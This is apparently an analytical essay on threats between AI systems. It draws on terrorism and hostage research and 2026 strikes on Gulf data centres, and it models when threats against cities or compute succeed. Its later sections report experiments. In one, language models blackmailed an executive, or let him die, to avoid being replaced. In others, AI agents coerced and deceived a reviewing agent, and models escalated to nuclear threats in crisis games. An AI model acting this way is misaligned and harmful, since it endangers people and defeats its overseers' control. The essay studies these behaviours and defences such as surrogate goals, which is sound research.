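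The political scientist Max Abrahms (2006), in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, examined 42 political aims of the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. The groups had achieved three of these aims, or 7%. Hezbollah drove multinational peacekeepers out of southern Lebanon in 1984 and Israeli forces out in 2000, and the Tamil Tigers won control of parts of Sri Lanka. Both groups attacked military and diplomatic targets more often than civilian ones, while the groups that mainly attacked civilians achieved none of their aims.

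Abrahms deliberately made it easy for a group to count as successful. He included partial successes and credited every success to the group's violence, even where a peace process may have helped. He treated limited gains as neither success nor failure, and counting them as successes would raise the success rate to 17%. He compares the groups' record with that of economic sanctions, which few people consider very effective but which worked 34% of the time in the most authoritative study he cites.

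He suggests that attacks on civilians fail because the target misreads their purpose. People tend to infer what someone wants from the consequences of their actions. So when a group kills civilians, the target concludes that the attackers want to destroy its whole society, even if they have asked only for a piece of territory, and it sees no point in conceding. The attack strengthens the threat but also weakens the promise of safety, because the target now expects more harm even if it complies.

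Pape found little use for bombing civilians, but he reported that six of 11 suicide terrorism campaigns between 1980 and 2003 preceded significant policy changes. Abrahms objects that ten of these campaigns targeted the same three countries, and that groups that mostly attacked military targets account for all the victories.

His own sample includes only groups that were still active after 2001, so it would omit a group that won everything it wanted in 1985 and disbanded. Weak groups may also attack civilians because they can't reach better-defended targets, in which case weakness could explain both why they attack civilians and why they fail.

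Page Fortna's study of 104 rebel groups in civil wars since 1989 avoids part of this problem by comparing rebels who used terrorism with rebels who didn't. According to Hot Air's *Does terrorism work?* (2015), Fortna found that terrorism can inflict pain with few resources and that groups using it are hard to eliminate completely, but that it is useless for taking or holding territory.

Abrahms also left out attempts to obtain money or free prisoners, which resemble a demand for a block of chips more than an attempt to overturn a government does. Economists have studied these demands in hostage-taking incidents. Sandler and Scott (1987), in *Terrorist Success in Hostage-Taking Incidents*, distinguished between carrying out a mission as planned and getting something for it. Gaibulloev and Sandler (2009), in *Hostage Taking*, applied this distinction to incidents from 1978 to 2005. They counted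 a negotiation as successful if the hostage-takers received some of what they first demanded. Kidnappers were more likely to succeed when they asked for money, and all kinds of hostage-takers did better in longer incidents.

The link with duration could be causal in either direction. A long siege may wear a government down, or a government's decision to negotiate may prolong the siege. Governments and families also have reasons to hide payments, so hostage-takers probably succeed more often than the data show.

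Conceding to kidnappers appears to encourage more kidnappings. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) compared three groups of countries that concede with different frequency. It estimated that terrorists' negotiating successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more over the longer period from 1978 to 2013. *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009) also found that past concessions did more to generate kidnappings than deaths or violent endings in past incidents did. These estimates of cause and effect depend on the statistical model, because countries that concede may differ in other ways that attract kidnappers.

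The larger increases would matter a great deal to an AI that expected more threats. A target that values the people at 1,000 and would lose 50 by complying should normally comply if it sees more than a 5% chance of harm. But if it already expects ten later threats, and a reputation for conceding would bring 64% to 87% more, complying now would lead to about six to nine extra demands. It would lose another 320 to 435 by meeting them, so it should comply now only if the chance of harm is above a threshold of between 37% and 49%.

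Hostage-taking can also work without a formal concession. RAND's *Kidnappings in Iraq Strategically Effective* (2005) reports that only the Philippines withdrew its troops from Iraq early to meet kidnappers' demands. But no new country agreed to send troops during the kidnappings, some companies left or stayed away, and security rose from 10% to 30% of costs. A study that counted only accepted demands would miss most of these effects.

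A few hostages can put more pressure on a government than a much larger number of deaths in a war. Good Authority notes that the failure to free American embassy staff held in Iran hurt President Jimmy Carter's 1980 re-election campaign. One likely reason is that a government can often save hostages with a modest concession, while to stop the deaths in a war it would have to give up what it is fighting for.

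### Successes that leave no trace

These studies mostly count threats that someone had begun to carry out. A threat that succeeds at once may cause no deaths or damage and leave no public record, so the studies could miss it.

Studying only the threats that were carried out could greatly understate how often threats work. In a hypothetical set of 100 threats to harm people, 50 targets quietly give in and 50 refuse. After the refusals, 30 threateners back down and 20 carry out the threat, and four of those 20 then win a concession. A study of the attacks would find a success rate of 20%, although 54% of the threats had succeeded.

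Three of Pape's four nuclear successes (Korea, Suez and Cuba) came without the attacker using a nuclear weapon. If he had looked only at places where bombs fell, he would have missed most of the evidence that threatening civilians can work.

Threats to resources can also succeed without being recorded, so missing cases distort the comparison only if they are more common for one kind of threat than the other. They may well be more common for threats to harm people when the threatened harm is terrible and the demand is small. But people don't usually make threats they expect to fail, which makes the recorded threats look more effective than an average threat would be. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

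### Data centres and gas plants in the war on Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in 2026 provides recent evidence about attacks on computing and energy. Soon after it began, Iranian drones directly struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another drone damaged a third data centre, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby, Fortune reported. The attacks disrupted banking and payments (Kahn 2026).

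Six months later, AWS announced that it couldn't restore data stored only in one of its three UAE zones (separate groups of data centres). Its whole Bahrain region was effectively offline. But most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or by copying data that was still accessible, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. AWS had set no date for a full recovery.

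These results fit the earlier point that such an attack could destroy an AI system kept in one place but only set back one with copies and spare chips elsewhere. Copies in neighbouring data centres would not have been enough. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* notes that they offer limited protection when an attacker physically destroys several sites in one region.

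Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and cited Amazon's support for the American military. There is no sign that Amazon or the United States conceded anything. The strikes may still have had an indirect effect, much like the kidnappings in Iraq. In September, the Wall Street Journal report *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) found that OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease for a large planned site in the UAE, although Emirati and American officials had announced the company as the first tenant. The report presents the attacks as a major new risk for investors but does not establish that they caused the delay.

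Repairing energy plants may take even longer. Iranian missiles damaged two of the 14 production units at Ras Laffan, Qatar's centre for liquefied natural gas, and removed 17% of the country's export capacity. QatarEnergy expected repairs to take three to five years (S&P Global, *QatarEnergy expects 3-5 years to repair LNG facilities after strikes*, 2026). One reason is that only three companies make the large gas turbines that such units need (Journal of Petroleum Technology, 2026). The same journal puts the damage to energy infrastructure across the region at $25 billion.

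Iran fired some of these missiles in retaliation for an Israeli strike on its South Pars gas field, according to Bloomberg's *Strikes on Qatar's LNG Crown Jewel Reshape the Future of Gas* (2026). Like the people of the threatened city, Qatar suffered because of a decision somebody else had made.

The clearest case of a threat with a demand attached came in March, when President Trump gave Iran 48 hours to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a vital shipping route, or see the United States destroy its power plants. Iran answered that it might attack power plants in the Gulf region, as Michigan Public's *Iran threatens strikes on Gulf power plants* (2026) reported. In what PBS described as a turnaround, Trump then suspended the threat for five days, citing productive talks. He later postponed the deadline several more times.

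Bloomberg's *Trump Issues Ultimatum to Hit Iran Power Plants After Rescue* (2026) reports that in early April Iran rejected another ultimatum, demanded compensation for war damage before it would fully reopen the strait, and kept striking its neighbours' energy sites. On 7 April, Trump warned that "a whole civilization will die tonight". With less than two hours left, he held off on condition that Iran accept a two-week ceasefire and reopen the strait, according to Fortune.

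Reopening the strait had been the original demand, so the threat may have won something. It is hard to tell what produced this result, because by then Trump was threatening power plants, bridges and the population all at once, in the middle of a war. He also made a concession by agreeing to pause the attacks. The ceasefire did not settle the conflict. In September, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) described the war as showing no signs of letting up.

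*Trump has delayed several deadlines for Iran* (Bedayn, 2026) describes a history of postponements that also illustrates a trade-off between the size of a threat and its credibility. A target that has watched several deadlines pass will presumably think the next threat is less likely to be real. The threatener can compensate by threatening something worse, since doubling the harm offsets halving the chance. An AI that had backed down before might therefore be tempted to threaten a whole city rather than a district.

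### How much computing stands in one place

How much a threatener can win by threatening computing depends partly on how much it could destroy in one attack. New sites can be very large. According to the Wall Street Journal report, the planned complex in the UAE would draw 5 gigawatts, more than twice the output of the Hoover Dam, and OpenAI was eventually to use 20% of it, which would put a gigawatt of one company's capacity in a single place. Amazon has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly for new infrastructure, and its announced data centre investments in Louisiana that year come to about $18 billion.

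These plans and budgets don't show how any one AI system spreads its work across sites, and that can determine whether a threat succeeds. Suppose an AI has computing capacity worth 100 and faces a demand for 10. If the capacity is split equally among ten sites, destroying one would remove only 10, the same amount demanded, so the AI gains nothing by complying. If one site holds 60, a threat against that site should succeed once the AI thinks the chance of it being carried out is above about 17%.

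The owner can respond by building data centres underground or spreading the work over more sites. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE has considered building underground since the strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja had argued that the heat and size of advanced AI data centres make this difficult, so such sites may be expensive. Spreading the work is easier, but requires spare chips while computing capacity is scarce.

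### How an AI might differ from a government

Governments have often accepted enormous civilian losses to pursue their war aims. Pape notes that Germany suffered food shortages in the First World War partly because its government moved workers, animals and chemical production from farming into the war effort. In the Second World War, Germany shifted hunger onto occupied Poland and Soviet territory. A human-protecting AI that counted every person equally could not ignore anyone's suffering, so C in Pape's formula could be far larger for it than for any government in his sample.

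That would make the city example more like a nuclear threat than an ordinary bombing campaign. The attack's speed would add to the resemblance, because killing most of a city's residents in a day would leave no time to evacuate or adapt.

But the comparison also depends on how many other people the AI protects. A city of 8 million is about 0.1% of the world's population, so if the AI protects everyone, the threat falls well below the 1% at which Pape rates civilian vulnerability as high. An AI that simply added up lives would count the same loss however many others it protected, but an AI protecting billions of people might have much more at stake in the wider conflict than in the city.

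Complying could put those other people in danger. The target that values the city at 1,000 would lose 50 by complying, but handing over the chips might also make it half a percentage point more likely to lose the conflict. If it counts losing the conflict as a loss of 20,000, because of the people who would suffer afterwards, complying loses it another 100 on average, and its threshold for giving in rises from 5% to 15%. If the chips made it five percentage points more likely to lose, no threat against that city alone would justify handing them over. An AI that cares a great deal about people could therefore refuse in order to protect others, much as governments have refused threats in order to win wars.

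An AI might also lack the anger that can harden human resistance after attacks on civilians, and consider only whether complying would prevent more harm. But Abrahms's explanation depends on what the target infers about the attacker's aims, not on anger, and an AI can draw inferences too. The mistake he describes is less likely if the target already knows that its rival is indifferent to people, since harming them would then reveal little new about the rival's goals.

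Pape's findings about denial do not support attacking infrastructure in general. Wrecking a country's electricity supply to make life miserable is a form of punishment, and he counts the bombing of power plants in Korea and Vietnam among the failures. Attacking an AI system's machines is closer to destroying an army than to blacking out a city, because the system needs them to plan and fight. This analogy provides some of the best support for the third view, but only when the attack would leave the target less able to resist.

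On balance, evidence from human conflicts suggests that attacking resources works better than harming people when the demand is large and the attack can cripple the other side. It gives much less reason to dismiss a threat to harm people when the demand is small and the threatened AI values those people highly and finds the threat credible.

### The levers compared

In the table, E marks entries based on evidence from human conflicts, and J marks judgements about AI systems. The E entries apply to AI systems only by analogy.

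| | People | Compute | Energy | Territory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost to attack, before retaliation** | Probably low where people lack protection (J) | Fairly low: a few drones disabled several data centres (E) | Fairly low: missile strikes removed 17% of Qatar's gas export capacity (E) | High: terrorism hasn't been enough to take or hold it (E) |
| **Loss to a target that values people** | Very large (J) | Large if the machines protect people, smaller with spare capacity elsewhere (J) | Large, because people need power too (J) | Depends on who lives there (J) |
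| **Loss to a target that doesn't** | None, unless it needs their work (J) | Temporary for work with distant backups, permanent for data without them (E) | Large if its machines have no other supply (J) | Small, unless the site holds chips, power or factories (J) |
| **Gain to the attacker from seizure** | Mainly bargaining power, such as ransom money (E) | Large if the chips still work (J) | Large if the plant still runs (J) | Large, with whatever stands on it (J) |
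| **Reversibility** | None for deaths (E) | Sites can stay offline for six months or more, and some data never returns (E) | A power cut can end at once, but a wrecked gas plant may take five years to repair (E) | The attacker can withdraw (J) |
| **Ease of proof** | Easy for one hostage (E), hard for a whole city (J) | Easy: customers notice failures (E) | Easy: lost output is visible (E) | Easy: satellites can show who is there (J) |
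| **Likely retaliation** | Strong from anyone who protects people, but rarely in kind (J) | Attacks on the attacker's own machines (J) | In kind: Iran answered a strike on its gas field by striking Qatar's gas plants (E) | An attempt to retake it (J) |

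## How present AI systems make threats and respond to them

Experiments on language models give more direct evidence than wars and kidnappings do, although the conflicts are simulated and the people in them are fictional. Researchers have tested models that make threats, models that receive them, and pairs with one model in each role.

### Blackmail to avoid replacement

The best-known experiment tests whether AI models will threaten a human. In 2025, Anthropic had 16 models from several developers manage a fictional company's email. The messages showed that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and was about to replace the model with another system. In the main version, the researchers had also told the model to serve American interests, a goal the company was abandoning. The researchers didn't tell any model to blackmail anyone, but 12 of the 16 did so in more than half of their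 100 runs.

In a more extreme version, Kyle was stuck in a server room with lethal oxygen and temperature levels, and the model could let him die by cancelling the automatic alert to the emergency services. Anthropic calls this scenario extremely contrived. The table gives the results for six of the models.

| Model | Blackmail, facing replacement and a goal conflict | Blackmail, facing replacement only | Let Kyle die, facing both |
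|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 90% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% |

In control runs where the models faced neither replacement nor a goal conflict, none of them blackmailed anyone. The models seem to have used threats as a means to an end, as an indifferent AI would.

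The experiment is evidence that some models would harm a person to reach a goal, but it doesn't test whether they would threaten a person to influence another AI. In the blackmail version, Kyle was both the person the model was trying to influence and the person who would suffer, like the engineer in Baumann's example. In the server-room version, the model made no demand, and Kyle's death would remove an obstacle.

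A few models revealed Kyle's affair, after which they could no longer use it to threaten him. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once told his wife while posing as an automated security system, and Gemini 2.5 Flash once told the whole company. The published rates count attempts at blackmail, so they don't measure how often a model would have exposed the affair if Kyle had refused.

The researchers had also made blackmail look like the only option, with emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody senior was available. Anthropic had tested the scenarios on two Claude models and revised them until those models misbehaved more often. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test, it blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. Its blackmail rate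 fell from 96% to 37% when it was given a rule against using personal affairs as leverage and two similar rules. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use.

### Threats from one AI agent to another

A different test, run on more recent models, covers both making threats and responding to them. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), one agent wanted approval for a piece of work and a second agent had to review it. The work always had a serious fault. It was a proposal that broke data protection rules, computer code with a security flaw, or a scientific report with undisclosed departures from its registered plan. The researchers told the first agent to win approval by persuasion, deception or coercion.

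For coercion, they gave it workplace tools that it could use against the reviewer or a named person. In the scientific setting, this person was an early-career researcher whose tenure depended on the publication. This is the closest of the experiments described here to the city example, because one AI threatens to harm a person to change another AI's decision. However, the harm is to the person's career or finances, not their life.

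The table shows how many percentage points higher the reviewer's approval rate was than in runs where the first agent only presented its work.

| Method | All runs with this instruction | Only runs in which the agent tried the method and kept to its other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 31 | 36 |
| Persuasion | 19 | 18 |
| Coercion | 6 | 15 |

Even the small effect of coercion may be overstated. The coercing agent could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended with the reviewer's first decision. The figure of 15 also leaves out agents that refused to coerce, which may differ in other ways from those that agreed. Using a method that avoids this problem, the researchers estimated the effect of attempting coercion at about 6 to 10 points.

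Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every run, and in 64% to 91% of runs they used a tool that put the named person at greater risk, but they gained little by doing so. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made threats in these settings and won approval in 18% of its runs, as often as Kimi and more often than Gemini (13%) or Grok (12%).

Reviewers mostly noticed the threats and disregarded them. When they rejected the work after a threat, they mentioned the threat 80% of the time and said it did not affect their assessment 77% of the time. When they approved the work, they never gave the threat as a reason. Smith and colleagues suggest that the first agent's arguments alone may have persuaded the reviewers, or may have let them yield to the threat without appearing to.

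A threatener would gain little from harming people if every AI responded like these reviewers. But the reviewers' task was to apply a policy, and nobody had asked them to protect the named person. The policy for reviewing code ruled out arguments based on organisational consequences. An AI that protects people couldn't treat harm to them as irrelevant to its decision. The result suggests that developers can make an agent hard to coerce by giving it a narrow job with strict rules, but such an agent would also ignore a threat it ought to take seriously.

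The Claude models stood out for how rarely they made threats, although the researchers had told them to coerce. Across all the settings, Claude Opus 4.6 expressed a threat in 17 of 2,221 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240. These rates are much lower than the blackmail rates of earlier Claude models. However, the models weren't threatened with replacement in these runs, so the results don't show how they would have treated Kyle.

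In a fourth setting, which had no reviewer, two AI assistants had to schedule a meeting, each for a different person. Each person's favourite slot clashed with something important in the other's calendar, and only one slot was acceptable to both. The first assistant scored 1 for its person's favourite slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for no meeting or a slot that clashed with something important in that person's calendar. If the assistant could be sure of getting the compromise, coercion would be worthwhile only if it had a better than even chance of working.

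When the researchers told the first assistant to coerce the other, it won its favourite slot in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% when it negotiated normally. But 44.7% of these coercive runs ended with no meeting, so its average score was only about 0.54. Coercion helped in 9 of the 18 pairings of models and hurt in 7. Most of the failures were against Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise instead of conceding.

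The researchers had forbidden the coercing assistant to give up its favourite slot, so it resembled a threatener that has committed itself in advance. This commitment succeeded when opponents gave in but was wasteful when they didn't. The coercion runs also had a lower message limit than the other runs, so a few more might have ended in a deal if the assistants had been allowed more messages.

### Nuclear threats between language models

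Payne's crisis games also test both roles, but in fictional scenarios with far higher stakes. Earlier studies used simpler simulations, including one from 2024 in which Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate conflicts. Payne ran 21 games between Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, including one game of each model against itself. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then chose their actions at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement.

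The models did roughly what they had announced about 70% of the time (75% for GPT-5.2, 72% for Claude and 50% for Gemini). Claude was reliable when little was at stake, but 70% of its actions in the middle of the range were more aggressive than it had announced. An opponent therefore couldn't count on restraint when Claude announced something mild. The target of a threat faces a similar problem when deciding whether complying would keep it safe.

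Threats usually failed. Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". The opponent de-escalated in the next turn after 77 of them (27%) and kept up or increased its level of force after the other 208. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and Claude made 34, but their success rates were almost the same. Opponents de-escalated even less often after nuclear weapons were used on the battlefield, in 14% or 18% of cases, depending on which of Payne's two counts is used.

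The models de-escalated only by using less force. The 30 options included eight concessions, the smallest a symbolic gesture, and no model ever chose one.

One of the options was to target major cities and demand surrender. Claude reached this level or a higher one in 64% of its games, GPT-5.2 in 36% and Gemini in 29%. Only Gemini deliberately launched the all-out attack, and it did so once, in the fourth turn of a game where, according to the briefing, whichever side struck first would probably survive. GPT-5.2 reached the same level twice by accident, because the simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one.

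Threats against cities were therefore common, models rarely carried them out, and no opponent formally conceded anything in response. The rules gave the models little reason to concede, so these results are weaker evidence that such threats are empty than they seem. Territory decided the winner, not the number of people killed, and the side that escalated further tended to gain territory. Some briefings warned that if a country backed down, others would desert or challenge it. A threat against cities also had only a limited effect on territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The models were playing national leaders who wanted to win, so neither side had to behave like an AI that values people for their own sake.

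The 27% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents would have de-escalated anyway. Payne notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

In one game with a 20-turn limit, Gemini relied on GPT-5.2's record and misjudged its threat. GPT-5.2 had often announced stronger action than it took, and Gemini had come to treat its nuclear warnings as bluffs. Near the end, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces. GPT-5.2 was losing and had almost no time left, so it chose a series of nuclear strikes. It stressed that these would avoid population centres, but the accident rule turned them into an all-out attack.

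GPT-5.2 lost all four open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. An AI that has always backed down after making threats may behave differently once it faces certain defeat in a conflict.

### Giving a threatener something harmless to threaten

The AI protecting humans might be unable to stop threats, but it could try to redirect them by adopting a *surrogate goal*. This is an added goal that it defends as firmly as its real one but that is harmless to violate.

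Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of a business owner who lets an AI agent make decisions for him. A rival demands that the business leave the local market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business. The owner can tell his agent in advance to treat the rival burning $100 as just as bad as the rival spending it on the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting its way. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out this threat, the rival still loses $100, but the owner loses nothing.

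According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann, whose payoff model appears earlier, coined the term in a blog post the following year.

If a harmless substitute wins the same concessions, an indifferent AI has nothing to gain by harming people. Take the example in which the threatener gains 50 if the target complies, loses 1 by attacking the city, and loses another 200 to retaliation. The target values the people at 1,000. Suppose it adopts the goal of preventing the threatener from destroying some of the threatener's own equipment, and counts that as a loss of 1,000 too. If the threatener always follows through after a refusal, the threats compare as follows:

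| Threat | Loss to the threatener if it follows through | Loss the target counts | People harmed | Threat pays if the chance of compliance is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To harm the city | 201 | 1,000 | The whole city | 80% |
| To destroy its own equipment worth 201 | 201 | 1,000 | None | 80% |
| To destroy its own equipment worth 1 | 1 | 1,000 | None | 2% |

The threatener stands to gain and lose the same amounts with the first threat as with the second. The third row shows why the threatener must stand to lose as much with the substitute as without it. Nobody would retaliate against an AI for breaking its own machines, so a substitute that reduced the threatener's losses would lead to threats that the fear of retaliation had previously prevented.

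The target would also have to allow for any doubts about the original threat. An AI can certainly destroy its own equipment, but it may be unable to harm a city. In the earlier example, the threatener had a 40% chance of following through, but such doubts reduced the chance of harm to the city to 10%. The chance that it would destroy its own equipment stays at 40%. If the target simply valued the equipment at 1,000, it would be willing to give up four times as much to save the equipment as to save the city. It should instead respond to the threat against the equipment as it would have responded to the threat against the city, with the same doubts.

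A surrogate goal doesn't determine whether the threat is believable. After a refusal, the threatener would still be better off backing down than destroying its own equipment. If it follows through anyway, because it has committed itself to doing so or misjudged the target, the people survive.

Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a surrogate goal, unlike a policy of never giving in, leaves the threatener no worse off. The target also doesn't have to judge how strong its bargaining position is, which it would have to do if it offered the threatener a fixed sum to leave it alone.

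### Testing surrogate goals on language models

The 2026 experiment tests models only in the target's role. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4, each with several versions of a threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant in the ordinary version, and to burn the same amount of its own money in the surrogate version. The scenarios also include a pointless threat that the model should ignore, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

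The aim was for a model to give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it would normally give in to the ordinary one. The researchers tried four methods:

- A plain prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught the model to answer both kinds of threat alike.
- A three-step scaffold, meaning a program that calls the model several times, asked it to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, and then respond to the translation. Each step was a separate conversation, so the model never saw the surrogate threat when it made its decision.
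- The fourth method was the same scaffold with a model fine-tuned for the translation step.

The researchers also checked for side effects in 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody had made a threat. An agent with a surrogate goal should behave normally in these situations. For example, it should not campaign against an art installation that burns banknotes.

| Method | How closely it matched ordinary responses to threats | Average change in behaviour where nobody made a threat |
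|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, with written reasoning | Poorly | Just over 5 percentage points |
| Plain prompt, without written reasoning | Poorly | More than 10 points |
| Fine-tuning | Most closely | About 9 points |
| Three-step scaffold | Almost as closely | 1 to 5 points |

The scaffold had the fewest side effects because the model receives the original question unchanged if the first step finds no surrogate threat. Fine-tuning and the scaffold had almost no effect on scores in general ability tests, while the plain prompt noticeably lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores.

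The comparison between fine-tuning and the scaffold is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and when they used the scaffold with it, it refused so many translations that only 55 of the 101 scenarios were usable. The models were also old by the time the paper appeared in April 2026. The fine-tuning dates from April 2024, and the other models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Newer models would probably do better at the detection and translation steps, but they may also respond differently to threats in the first place.

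By default, some of the older models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, until the researchers added instructions to prevent it. A model that already gives in to threats that would harm nobody, such as one about pizza, has no need of a surrogate goal.

Each model could only give in or refuse. In a real conflict, the AI protecting humans could also evacuate the city, call for help or make a counter-offer, so it is less clear what the matching response to a surrogate threat would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

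### Whether a threatener would aim at the substitute

That experiment included no threatener, so it did not test the main objections. A surrogate goal protects people only if the threatener believes the goal is real and chooses to target it instead of them.

The threatener has good reason to suspect that the human-protecting AI is only pretending to care about the equipment, since the pretence could draw threats away from the city and let the AI refuse them all at no loss to itself. A threatener that suspected this would go back to threatening people. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in its 2026 research agenda, is looking into whether an AI could reassure a rival by openly adopting the surrogate goal and letting the rival verify the change. Verification would be difficult with present models because nobody can reliably read their goals. A scaffold might be easier to check, because the program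 that translates the threats is short and readable, but the rival would still have to know that this program was in control.

Even a threatener that believes the target has the surrogate goal may have no reason to threaten the equipment instead of the city if the target cares equally about both. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the target could commit to giving in slightly less often to threats against the real goal. But if the threatener overlooked the surrogate goal and threatened the city, that commitment would make harm to people more likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk's version avoids this by having the target value the surrogate goal slightly more than the real one. If the target counted the equipment as a loss of 1,010 and the city as 1,000, the threatener could win slightly more by threatening the equipment, and the target would respond to threats against people as before.

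A small difference should be enough for an AI that doesn't care whether it harms a city or breaks its own machines when both take the same resources. It wouldn't be enough for an AI that wanted people to suffer, or for one that spitefully wanted to deprive its rival of what that rival really values. Surrogate goals therefore suit the indifferent threatener this problem assumes, but protect less well against a cruel or spiteful one.

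Another objection is that once everyone expects threats to be harmless, the target has less to fear from refusing and may bargain harder. The threatener can foresee this, so it may reject the substitute and keep threatening people, because those threats give it more leverage.

The Center on Long-Term Risk treats this as part of a wider question about *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. Examples include surrogate goals and the renegotiation clauses for program games described earlier. In another example, two AI systems that fail to agree simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting a real one.

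The group's answer is that the other side will join such an arrangement only if joining doesn't lead to higher demands. It considers two ways to define this condition:

- *Participation independence* means that an agent demands the same whether or not the other side joins.
- *Foreknowledge independence* means that it demands the same as it would have if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't join.

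An AI that demands 60% of a resource from everyone meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that its rival would reject the arrangement. The group hasn't settled which condition is necessary. If the second is, an AI should probably adopt its surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitment, so that it already has something to lose from the threats when it makes its demands.

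The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to adopt arrangements like these by default, but it isn't confident of this. It has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, and it plans to test them in simulated negotiations, possibly including Payne's crisis games. It also worries that a sensible safety rule could prevent an AI from adopting such an arrangement. If developers forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AI systems then kills everyone who could give that approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal.

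The group suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any human. This might prevent later harm, but it would come too late for people who had already died. To protect a city, developers would have to approve the surrogate goal or build it in before anyone made a threat.
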